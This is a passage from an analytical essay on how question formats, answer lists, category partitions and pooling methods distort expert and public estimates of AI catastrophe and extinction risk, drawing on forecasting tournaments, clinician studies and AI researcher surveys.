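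An expert with a considered view is less easily swayed by one questionnaire, but may have formed that view around percentages. Karger recalled experts who based their forecasts on the risk estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and superforecasters who objected that this was just one philosopher's opinion. An expert who has heard 5%, 10% and 20% quoted for years might give 5% in any format. That consistency would show that the expert remembers a number, but would show little about how finely they had weighed the risk.

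The experts' views also shifted somewhat. According to Karger, the AI experts' median for extinction by AI by 2100 fell from 6% in the first, private round to 3% at the end, while the superforecasters' median fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. Persuasion and news about AI during those months may explain some of this. Dropouts may too, since 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

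There is better evidence that the percentage format didn't force superforecasters to give high answers. Their median for extinction was 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.01% from engineered pathogens, so they could express a risk of 1 in 10,000 as a percentage when they believed it. The domain experts on nuclear war gave 0.55%. In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI, and the sceptical group put the risk at 0.1%. These people could plainly think of numbers below 1%, but they might still have gone lower in a 1-in-X format.

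Professional training doesn't necessarily remove format effects. In 2000 Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, whose job included assessing such risks, whether they would discharge a patient from a mental hospital. When the clinicians read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41% refused. When they read that the patient had a 20% likelihood of doing so, 21% refused. But they were reacting to a number rather than stating one, and clinicians may be less used to probabilities than people who build machine-learning systems.

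Karger said in 2024 that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". The institute had not tried the reference examples on experts or superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, also acknowledge that even skilled forecasters have limited ability to forecast rare or unprecedented events. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), a paper on forecasting tournaments and their critics, says it is unclear how much the methods behind superforecasting improve judgments of rare, high-impact events.

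The Forecasting Research Institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023) proposed testing whether top forecasters judge tiny probabilities consistently, and whether they judge them accurately in simulated worlds where the right answer is known. A year later Karger described an experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on different ways of asking about low probabilities. Some ways produced more accurate forecasts than others, but only a few hundred people had taken part and Karger didn't know whether the result would hold. The institute still listed methods for low-probability forecasts as future work after July 2025, and no results seem to have appeared since. No one seems to have published a test of percentages against "one chance in X" with AI experts either. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) still gives expert estimates of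 an AI-related catastrophe as percentages (0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050).

### A lower answer can be a worse one

The 1-in-X answers may not be the public's real opinion, even though people gave them after learning something about small probabilities. The median answer, 1 in 15 million, is a very strange estimate of the chance of human extinction from all causes by 2100. At a constant yearly risk, it implies that humanity can expect to last about 1.2 billion years, roughly twice as long as animals have existed. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies an extinction risk of about 1 in 13,000 over the same 78 years. Humans are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, so a lower figure is reasonable, but the public's median was more than a thousand times lower, and the mammal figure doesn't include any risk from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or AI.

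The 5% estimate implies that humanity can expect to last only about 1,500 years. Our species' long survival doesn't support this estimate, but it doesn't refute it either, because people who give such estimates usually think that new technology has raised the risk. Karger recounted that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told an interviewer she was an optimist about AI causing extinction and then put the chance at perhaps 15%. If an optimist gives 15%, some people must be using percentages to express a mood more than a probability.

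Reference examples can also push an answer up. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American will die from a bee or wasp sting. Her first guess was below one in a million. Karger then mentioned the 1-in-300,000 figure for lightning, and she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the true figure is about 1 in 50,000, so her first answer was at least 20 times too low, and the example brought her close. This is only one person's answer to one question, but researchers can use questions like it to score a format because the true frequency is known. A format that works for bee stings may still not work for AI extinction, which has no base rate.

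Morris mentions a more cautious response from some advocates of the precautionary principle, who argue that if forecasters can't reliably tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, society should treat the lower forecast as if it were the higher one. A reader replied that the mistakes probably aren't symmetric. People who believe 0.000001% are more likely to say 0.001% than the other way round, because they rarely think about anything that unlikely. The public survey shows that the opposite mistake is also possible when a questionnaire shows people numbers like 1 in 10 million.

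### What the tournament's forecasters got right

Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions, including four about AI. Three were about language models' scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

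| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On all four questions, the group that gave the lower probability was further from the truth. Under the logarithmic rule, the superforecasters' 2.3% for the olympiad scores −3.8 and the experts' 8.6% scores −2.5. An answer of 1 in 30 million would have scored −17.2. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same ordering over a more recent 18 months, with superforecasters and the public underestimating AI progress most and AI experts underestimating it less.

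This doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction. The four questions are closely related, so they amount to fewer than four independent tests, and a person can foresee rapid progress without knowing whether it will be dangerous. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Karger and colleagues report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, so short-range questions do little to distinguish them from other participants.

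Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Anyone who habitually gives tiny probabilities will look accurate on such questions until one of the events occurs.

The public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the tournament's median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile. The people whose extinction estimates fell 600,000-fold were therefore also poor forecasters of ordinary events, which is some reason to expect a smaller shift from experts. The next group of questions resolves in 2030. On one of them, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

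## Lists of answer options and ready-made categories

Some surveys give respondents a list of probabilities to choose from, or a set of outcomes to divide 100% between, instead of a blank for a number. A different list can halve the average answer, even when the respondents assess that kind of risk for a living.

### A list with more small numbers

American courts and hospitals often need to know how likely a patient with a mental disorder is to become violent. In *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, Slovic and Monahan gave short descriptions of eight hypothetical patients to 137 forensic clinicians, most of them psychologists, with a median of 12 years in practice. For each patient, the clinicians circled the probability that the person would harm someone in the next three years. Seventy clinicians chose from a list that ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The other 67 chose from a list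 that began with "less than 1 chance in 1,000", 1 in 1,000, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, then rose in steps of five to 40% and ended with "greater than 40%".

| | Steps of ten | More small options |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of harm | 41% | 19% |
| Answers of 10% or less | 20% | 49% |
| Answers above 40% | 45% | 9% |
| Patients judged dangerous | about 33% | about 33% |
| Patients to hospitalise by force if they refused to go | about 35% | about 35% |

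The second mean depends partly on how the researchers scored the open-ended options (they counted "greater than 40%" as 70%), but the share of answers above 40% does not. That share fell by four-fifths. It should have stayed about the same if the extra options had only helped clinicians be more exact about small risks, because a clinician who thought a patient was 60% likely to harm someone could say so, at least roughly, on either list.

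The clinicians with more small options called the same proportion of patients dangerous as the other clinicians did, so they did not think the patients were safer. The average estimates for the eight patients had a correlation of 0.99 across the two lists. Slovic and Monahan concluded that people had treated the list as a rating scale, choosing a position without much regard for its number. Their earlier experiment with 191 young adults, mostly students, fits this explanation. People using steps of ten typically began to call a patient dangerous at 60%, and people with the small options at 20%. Those are the seventh of 11 options and the eighth of 13, both a little over halfway up the list.

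The same number therefore meant different things on different lists. Clinicians who gave a patient a 20% chance of harming someone called that patient dangerous 2% of the time if their list used steps of ten, and 53% of the time if it had the small options.

Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, tested whether the effect depended on invented patients or on unfamiliarity with probabilities. They wrote to all 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law and got 409 replies. The clinicians judged summaries of real hospital cases. Those given more small answer options again gave lower estimates. The difference remained when clinicians received instruction in how to make such judgments. It also remained when they were asked for relative frequencies (how many patients like this one would harm someone) instead of probabilities.

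The answer options may influence some AI researchers less than they influenced the clinicians, because these researchers already have a number in mind. A researcher who has told colleagues "about 10%" for years can look for 10% on any list that includes it. The clinicians were meeting each patient for the first time, so they had no number in mind before they saw the list. Researchers who have never settled on a number are in much the same position, except that they have no past cases to compare with.

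### Two surveys of AI safety researchers

Two 2021 surveys of people working on long-term AI risk got very different answers, possibly in part because only one of them used a list of answer options. In that survey, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 75 researchers for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, meaning human extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. Respondents chose from 33 options between 0.0001% and 100%. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 23%.

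Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about AI, had 44 people supply their own number. He asked how likely the future is to be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. The median was 30% and the mean about 40%. Bensinger's question was narrower in one way, since it left out deliberate misuse of AI, which Clarke and his colleagues had included. That should have lowered his respondents' answers.

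Bensinger suggested that the list was part of the explanation. It had 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, and he argued that people take so many small options as a hint that small answers are normal. The small options also came first, so respondents might have started from 0.0001% and worked upwards, though he doubted that the order mattered much. The middle option of the 33 was 20%, so anyone who used the list as a rating scale, as the clinicians did, would have chosen 20% to express moderate worry.

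An effect as large as the one in the clinicians' study would be enough to explain the gap between the two surveys. The clinicians' mean with more small options was a little under half of the mean with steps of ten, and the mean in the survey with a list was a little over half of Bensinger's. But the two surveys also had different respondents. Of the 27 people who gave Bensinger an affiliation, 5 were MIRI staff, and their mean answer was 80%. In the other survey, 1 of 43 was on MIRI's staff.

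| Bensinger's respondents | Number | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 44 | 40% | 30% |
| MIRI staff | 5 | 80% | 70% |
| People who gave no affiliation | 17 | 45% | 35% |
| Everyone else | 22 | 28% | 26% |

Without MIRI staff and people who gave no affiliation, the mean in Bensinger's survey is only five points above the mean in the other survey. With 22 people, that difference could easily be due to chance. The gap between the medians, 26% against 10%, is harder to dismiss as chance.

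The surveys also invited different people. Bensinger wrote to people at OpenAI and DeepMind. Clarke and his colleagues did not, but they included a range of smaller groups, many of which did not work mainly on advanced AI. Including OpenAI's staff can't explain Bensinger's higher result, because their mean was only about 21%. Respondents who knew Bensinger's views may have leaned towards them. "Existential catastrophe" also sounds more extreme than a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been, although both surveys were meant to measure roughly the same idea. One of the people behind the larger survey attributed the gap to wording, chance and Bensinger's connection with MIRI.

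The two surveys are therefore weak evidence that lists affect AI safety researchers. Even with identical questions and perfectly matched samples, they would have been too small to reliably detect a twofold effect, which takes about 390 people per group. They had 119 in total.

### Starting from an even split

Listing outcomes instead of probabilities can cause partition dependence, in which people's estimates drift towards an even split across the listed outcomes. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggested that people start by giving every event the same probability (an *ignorance prior*) and then adjust too little for what they know.

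A question's wording can suggest a number of outcomes without listing them. Asking how likely it is that Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week suggests two possibilities, that it will be or it won't, and an even split gives 50%. Asking how likely it is that the hottest day of next week will be Sunday suggests seven possibilities, one for each day, and an even split gives about 14%. The event is the same in both questions, but in earlier experiments on questions like these, answers moved towards the even split that the wording suggested.

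Training in probability doesn't prevent the bias. Fox and Clemen found it among leading experts in decision analysis, the field that designs procedures for eliciting probabilities. They also found that it shrinks as people know more about the subject. AI safety experts know a great deal about AI systems, but that knowledge helps them much less in judging whether a particular disaster would kill a thousand people or a million.

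Robert Clemen and Canan Ulu later turned the idea into a simple model, in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (2008). A judged probability is a mixture of the person's real assessment of the event and an equal share. With n categories and a weight a on the equal share, it can be written as

judged probability = (1 − a) × belief + a × (1/n)

If someone believes a catastrophe has a 2% chance, but gives that belief 60% of the weight in their answer and an even split across five categories the other 40%, they will answer 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 20% = 9.2%. With ten categories they would answer 5.2%, and with only two, "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", they would answer 21.2%. Beliefs above the even share are lowered instead, so with five categories a belief of 60% becomes an answer of 44%.

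A pull toward dividing probability evenly among the options fits two puzzling means in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The mean was 9% for an "extremely bad" outcome, which was one of five options on the form, and 16.2% for extinction or a similar disaster, which had a single answer box. If respondents to the second question think of two possibilities, that the disaster happens or that it doesn't, an even split gives 20% in the first question and 50% in the second. A belief of about 5.5% in both cases, averaged with the even split at weights of 76% and 24%, reproduces both means.

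However, the researchers can't all have been pulled toward 50% that strongly. Anyone who gave a 50% default a weight of 24% would answer at least 12%, and the median on both questions was 5%. If partition dependence is the explanation, it must have changed the estimates of a minority of the researchers a lot and those of most researchers very little. That pattern is hard to distinguish from a minority writing 50% to mean "I don't know".

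### A hundred points over five levels

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to spread 100 points over five levels of harm, a task close to those in the partition experiments. The study was a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which people see one another's anonymous answers and can revise their own. The experts answered for each risk they knew about, looking ahead to September 2030. The levels were defined for ten kinds of harm, including damage to democracy and privacy. The definitions for deaths and financial losses were as follows.

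| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more |

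The experts put the probability of "catastrophic" harm from dangerous AI capabilities at a mean of 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%) if organisations and governments took no additional measures against AI risks. They then gave estimates assuming "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, and the mean for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%. But the probability of catastrophic harm stayed above 5% for all 24 risks, including toxic content and a lack of transparency in AI systems.

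An even split over five levels puts 20% on "catastrophic". A pull towards that split would have raised figures below 20%, but it can't explain the highest figures in the study, which are above 20%. The table shows the average belief that each reported mean would imply if the experts gave the even split a tenth or a quarter of the weight.

| Risk | Reported mean | Belief, if weight is 10% | Belief, if weight is 25% |
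|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 21.7% | 22.0% |
| Competition between AI developers | 16.6% | 16.2% | 15.5% |
| False information | 12.8% | 12.0% | 10.4% |
| Dangerous capabilities, with mitigations | 12% | 11.1% | 9.3% |
| Competition, with mitigations | 7% | 5.6% | 2.7% |
| A risk at 5% | 5% | 3.3% | 0% |

The reported means also limit how strong the pull toward equal shares can have been. With a weight of 40%, as in the example of the 2% belief, every expert would give "catastrophic" at least 8%, but the mean for competition under mitigations was 7%. If every expert was pulled toward five equal shares, the average weight was at most 35% for that risk, and at most a little over 25% for a risk with a mean just over 5%. Some experts left levels empty. One, judging discrimination by AI, put 70 points on "substantial", 30 on "severe" and none on "catastrophic".

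The study's strongest hint of an even split comes from the welfare of AI systems, one of the 24 risks, which the scale didn't fit. None of the ten kinds of harm in the definitions covered harm to an AI, so the researchers told the experts to adapt the human rights column. Experts complained that this was difficult, and several wrote that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing more than a view of the risk. Yet this risk, too, got more than 5% for "catastrophic" even with mitigations. People who don't know how to apply a scale but have 100 points to distribute may well put some on every level. The researchers advise against reading much into these ratings and left them out of their main figures.

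Dividing 100% by the number of levels on the form may also give the wrong equal share. For some of these risks, worldwide losses below $100 million over five years are barely conceivable. Cybercrime already costs more than $10 billion a year, which is why Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold for "catastrophic" from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test. An expert on cyberattacks who reads the definitions literally can rule out the bottom three levels. An even split between the remaining two, "severe" and "catastrophic", gives each 50%. For such an expert, even an estimate of 21.5% might be too high because of the format.

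The change of threshold also left a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic", so experts had to decide for themselves where to put a loss of $50 billion, for example. The researchers considered adding a sixth level but thought it would make the task harder without improving the measurements much. A sixth level would also have lowered each level's share under an even split from 20% to about 17%.

Seeing other people's answers would not necessarily correct this. In the later rounds, the experts' previous answers were already filled in, and the experts could look at the group's distribution. If many of them had started near an even split, the feedback would have shown them that others had done the same.

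### Comparing the panel with forecasters

Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies. They warn that their panel consists of risk specialists without a forecasting record, and that small changes in the definitions could move a risk above or below 10%. They also doubt that the definitions within each severity level are equivalent. A permanent authoritarian takeover of the world counts as "catastrophic", the same level as a million deaths, though it might belong in the same level as a hundred million deaths.

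The researchers compare their results with forecasting tournaments, which put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. The 21.5% figure is about 60 times the top of that range. But the tournaments counted only events that killed about 800 million people, while the panel's "catastrophic" level also included any loss of $100 billion, roughly a thousandth of the world's yearly output. They note that forecasts on a public platform for a milder event, 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, were within a factor of ten of their own.

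Most of the 60-fold gap could therefore come from the definition. Some could come from who answered, since specialists tend to give higher estimates than forecasters, and some from the five levels. We can't tell from the published means how much each contributed, because every expert used the same levels.

The researchers have published the individual answers, which could be checked for partition dependence. Many answers of 20-20-20-20-20, or many of exactly 20% for "catastrophic", would suggest that people started from an even split, as would answers that were closer to even in the first round than in the last. A mean of 21.5% could also come from a divided panel in which most people wrote 5% and a few wrote 80%, and the format would then matter less. The researchers report that experts disagreed sharply about how many points to give catastrophic outcomes.

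An experiment would be better evidence. Researchers could randomly give half of the experts the original five levels and the other half a version that splits "catastrophic" into three levels (1 to 10 million deaths, 10 to 100 million, and more than 100 million, with corresponding losses). These three levels cover the same events as the original one, so their probabilities should add up to the same figure. Under the mixture model, the total would be higher, because an even split over seven levels gives the three of them 43% instead of 20%. An expert who believes the probability is 10.4% and puts 25% weight on the even split would report 12.8% on the five-level form and 18.5% on the seven-level form. Dividing the difference between the two groups' means by 23 percentage points (43 minus 20) would estimate the weight.

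Detecting a difference of 5.7 points would take about 340 experts in each group if their answers varied as much as the 120 experts' ratings of dangerous capabilities did. A design that needs fewer experts would have each expert use one form for a randomly chosen half of their risks and the other form for the rest. Each expert's general level of worry would then affect both forms equally and largely cancel out when the forms are compared.

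Under Clemen and Ulu's model, subtraction can also cancel the pull. Suppose an expert separately judges the probability that harm will be "negligible" and the probability that it will be "either negligible or catastrophic". Each is a yes-or-no question, so each answer contains the same a × 50%. Subtracting the first answer from the second removes this term and leaves (1 − a) times the belief in catastrophe. Doing the same for all five levels gives numbers that add up to 1 − a, so dividing each by their total recovers the beliefs. For a small risk, however, the result is a small difference between two large numbers. If the expert rounds both to the nearest 5%, a belief of 2% may come out as zero.

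### Seven boxes for extinction

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed a lecture audience at Harvard in March 2026. It combined a list of probabilities with a set of categories by giving each of its seven answer options a description in words.

| Option | Description | Value used in calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Very unlikely or impossible | 2.5% |
| 5–20% | Unlikely | 12.5% |
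| 20–40% | Possible but unlikely | 30% |
| 40–60% | Roughly a coin flip | 50% |
| 60–80% | More likely than not | 70% |
| 80–95% | Very likely | 87.5% |
| Above 95% | Near certain | 97.5% |

The organisers used ranges to make the question easy for a general audience. They adapted the question from AI Impacts, whose headline result was a median of 5% among AI researchers. These ranges would have changed that result even if every researcher's estimate had stayed the same. An estimate of exactly 5% falls in the second range, which counts as 12.5%, while an estimate of 4.9% counts as 2.5%.

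The descriptions may matter as much as the numbers. A person who thinks AI has a 3% chance of wiping out humanity may find that terrifying and hesitate to tick a box marked "very unlikely or impossible". They may instead choose the next box up, which counts as a probability five times as high.

The Harvard options are skewed in the opposite direction from those in the 2021 survey. Each survey below had different respondents and, except for the two groups of clinicians, a different question, so the table can't show that the lists caused the answers.

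| List | Options | Options entirely below 5% | Middle option | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, steps of ten | 11 | 1 | 50% | Mean 41% |
| Clinicians, more small options | 13 | 4 | 15% | Mean 19% |
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett | 33 | 9 | 20% | Median 10% |
| Harvard audience, before the talk | 7 | 1 | 40–60% | Median 40–60% |

The Harvard audience's median fell in the middle box, which a person with no definite view might well choose. But many of these people had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which would explain a high median at least as well. Only 10 of the 89 described their knowledge of the subject as expert, so the result is weak evidence about AI safety experts.

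The organisers mainly wanted to know whether the event changed people's minds. The boxes can't be the reason that 29 people moved up and only 6 moved down, because everyone saw the same boxes before and after. But they do make the size of the change uncertain. A move from 19% to 21% counts as 17.5 points, while a move from 4% to 0.04% counts as no change. Eight of the ten self-described experts ticked the same box both times, so they may have kept their views or changed them only within that box's range.

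### Three scenarios for 2030

A dispute in November 2025 was about categories that described the future in words. The Forecasting Research Institute had given its standing panel of experts three scenarios for AI by the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, write songs as good as a major label's, and run household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher.

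A critic on a public forum objected that the slow scenario already described very fast progress, which left no option for someone who expected less. Calling it "slow" and putting it at the bottom of the range might also suggest to the experts that expecting anything less was unreasonable. An author of the institute's report replied that the question asked which scenario would match reality *best*, so the slow scenario also covered everything slower, and that some panel members thought it had already come true. A year later, leading AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the software part of the scenario, at least, no longer looks aggressive.

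The "best match" rule gives every respondent an option to choose, but it groups different views together. An expert who expects AI to stall completely and one who expects exactly what the slow scenario describes both choose "slow". The institute's author said the question was not designed to capture extreme outcomes, and that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse.

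Partition dependence, the pull toward an even split across the listed options, was probably a smaller problem. The panel's average probabilities were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate. An even split over the three scenarios would give each 33%. If the experts gave that even split a quarter of the weight in their answers, their underlying belief in rapid progress would have been about 20% instead of the reported 23%.

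The critic's later objection was more damaging. The experts had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario when looking back at the end of 2030, but the institute reported those percentages as the scenarios' probabilities. The two can differ a great deal. Suppose one expert is certain that progress will be ambiguous, and that 40% of the panel will call it rapid and 60% moderate. Another sees a 40% chance of a transformation so obvious that everyone will call it rapid, and a 60% chance that nobody will. Both should predict that 40% will choose "rapid", even though the first expert thinks a majority for "rapid" is impossible.

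The institute's author at first defended the presentation, saying that predicting other people's judgments is an established way to get an answer that can be scored later. After a second critic took up the point, the institute rewrote the passage in December 2025 to say that the average expert expects 23% of panel members to choose the rapid scenario.

The first critic also cited the public's 1-in-X answers as proof of how much a question's form can change an estimate. The institute's author thought this confused the difficulty of measuring very small probabilities with the effect of how a question describes the possibilities. The author agreed that framing matters in every survey, and said the institute was testing the effects of framing on the panel and would publish more of the results.

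## Pooling, multiplying and comparing with thresholds

How much a rounded answer distorts a published figure depends on how an analyst uses the answer. Suppose seven experts estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe and answer 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The median is the fourth answer, 5%, and the mean is about 10.2%.

Some analysts prefer the *geometric mean of odds*. They convert each answer to log-odds, average those, and convert the result back to a probability. This amounts to multiplying the seven odds together and taking the seventh root, so a single 0% makes the pooled estimate 0%, even though five of these seven experts put the risk at 1% or more. If the most sceptical expert had written 0.001% instead, the calculation would be

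(0.00001 × 0.0010 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.0526 × 0.111 × 1)^(1/7) ≈ 0.0118

Odds of 0.0118 correspond to a probability of about 1.2%. The median doesn't change, and the mean rises by about a seven-thousandth of a percentage point.

The last three rows below start from the panel with 0.001% in place of 0%.

| Panel | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As answered | 5% | 10.2% | 0% |
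| 0.001% in place of 0% | 5% | 10.2% | 1.2% |
| The 0% left out | 5% | 11.9% | 3.7% |
| The two lowest answers written as 1% | 5% | 10.4% | 4.2% |
| The two 5% answers were really 3% and 7% | 3% | 10.2% | 1.1% |
| The 50% answer was really 5% | 5% | 3.7% | 0.8% |

Rounding near zero distorts the geometric mean most. If the two most sceptical experts had to use whole percentages and refused to write 0%, the geometric mean would more than triple, while the arithmetic mean would rise by about 0.3 percentage points. The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the high answers, and the 50% alone contributes 7.1 of its 10.2 points. Rounding affects the median only when it changes answers in the middle of the group.

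Someone who thinks one of the seven experts is exactly right, but has no idea which, should use the mean. The geometric mean of odds handles new evidence better. If every expert learns a fact that multiplies their odds by ten, the pooled odds also multiply by ten, which isn't true of the mean. But the geometric mean also lets one very low answer pull the pooled odds towards zero. In this panel, each further tenfold cut in the lowest answer lowers the pooled odds by 28%, and an expert may have no real basis for choosing between 0.001% and 0.0001%.

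### Zeros in the 2022 tournament

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, 7 of 163 forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100 were exactly 0%, and 6 of those 7 came from superforecasters. So were 10 of 161 forecasts of extinction from nuclear war and 5 of 157 forecasts of extinction from any cause. Forecasters didn't have to round to zero, since the lowest nonzero forecast for AI was about one in 100 billion. Those who wrote 0% probably meant that the risk was too small to be worth estimating.

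To calculate a geometric mean, an analyst has to drop answers of 0% or replace them, and either choice affects the result. Without the zeros, the geometric mean of the AI forecasts, converted to a risk per year, is 0.0055%. Replacing the seven zeros with one in a million by 2100 would lower that figure by about 30%, and replacing them with one in 100 billion would lower it by more than half. AI Impacts' 2022 survey would be much harder to pool this way, because a quarter of its respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a 0% chance.

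The choice of average also matters, but less than the choice of which forecasters to believe. With zeros excluded from both, the tournament's arithmetic mean for AI extinction was 22 times its geometric mean. The forecast at the 95th percentile was about 489,000 times the one at the 5th.

### Multiplying the steps of a disaster

An analyst can split a catastrophe into steps, ask for the chance of each one and multiply the answers, instead of asking for the chance of the catastrophe directly. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate a risk by multiplying together how often someone or something starts a harmful chain of events, how likely the chain is to run to its end, and how much harm results. If the chain has several necessary steps, its probability is the product of the steps' probabilities.

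Suppose a disaster takes three steps and each has a 12% chance. The chance of all three is 0.12 × 0.12 × 0.12, or 0.17%. If an expert rounds each step to 10%, the product is 0.10%. Rounding makes the estimate for each step 17% too low and the product 42% too low.

Splitting can still be worthwhile, because rounding three moderate numbers to the nearest ten points distorts the result less than rounding one small number to the nearest point. An expert asked to give the 0.17% directly, in whole percentages, would have to choose between 0% and 1%, and 1% is almost six times too high.

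Rounding errors also partly cancel, because rounding raises some estimates and lowers others. If three steps have probabilities of 12%, 8% and 10%, rounding each to 10% changes their product by only 4%. Biases don't cancel, because they shift every estimate in the same direction. Suppose a model multiplies ten estimates and each is wrong by a factor of 1.2. If the errors are random in direction, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.8. If all ten estimates are too high, the product will be 6.2 times too high.

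A pull towards 50%, like the one Enke and Graeber describe, can make a disaster seem too likely if it takes a few unlikely steps, and too unlikely if it takes many likely ones. If an expert gives 10% of the weight to a default of 50% and the rest to her actual estimate, she will turn 12% into 15.8%. Three such steps will then multiply to 0.39% instead of 0.17%. She will also turn 90% into 86%, so ten such steps will multiply to 22% instead of 35%.

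Ignoring the connections between steps can distort a risk estimate far more than rounding does. If one skill decides all three steps, so that an attacker who manages one will manage them all, the chance of disaster is 12%, about 70 times the product of the three probabilities. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, their September report on a workshop with 22 experts, that most current risk models assume independence with little justification. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping the malware avoid detection. Modelling these links is laborious, because ten quantities form 45 pairs.

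An interviewer can partly address the problem by asking for the chance of each step *given that the previous one succeeded*. This works only if the expert keeps the condition in mind through dozens of questions.

### Nine experts and a ransomware attack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) applies the method to hackers who use AI. Its nine models range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attack.

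Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine models, which covers a ransomware attack on a small company (criminals lock the company's data and demand payment). The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. Each expert had to estimate the model's ten risk factors at five levels of AI ability, which made 50 sets of estimates per person. Each set consisted of a best guess with bounds, a level of confidence in those bounds, and reasons.

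Tasks from two tests of hacking skill defined the levels of ability. For each task, the experts imagined an AI system that could solve it and all easier tasks, then estimated the risk factor for attackers with full access to that system. Superforecasters then led an online discussion, and the experts went through the estimates a second time.

To save work, the researchers skipped any step that already succeeds at least 85% of the time without AI. This reduces accuracy only slightly, because AI's help with such a step could multiply the product by at most 1.18.

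Some answers suggest that the experts struggled. One expert gave the same estimate at all five levels of AI ability for one risk factor. Another gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline for attackers without AI. Experts who take their colleagues' disagreement seriously should give wider ranges when their best guesses are further from the group's average. The researchers found that the correlation between range width and distance from the average ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

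For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five cybersecurity experts. They also had it make estimates for the ransomware model, which allowed a comparison with the humans. Its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. After multiplication, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the AI's. Multiplication can produce such a gap even when the probabilities match, because if three quantities are each 70% lower, their product is about 37 times lower.

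Murray and colleagues pooled the nine human experts' estimates by simulation. Each simulated result used the numbers of one expert, chosen at random, so the average result is a mean across experts, which a few high answers can pull up. This average was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated results. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

Jackson, Murray and colleagues treat elicitation as an open problem. Few people understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity, and the procedures are slow and expensive. It's unclear whether superforecasters can judge how much a given AI ability helps with one step of an attack. Using AI systems as the experts is circular, because they would be assessing systems much like themselves. Jackson and colleagues also suggest that modellers rely on elicitation partly because existing tests of AI systems measure the wrong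 things, and that better tests would leave less to guess.

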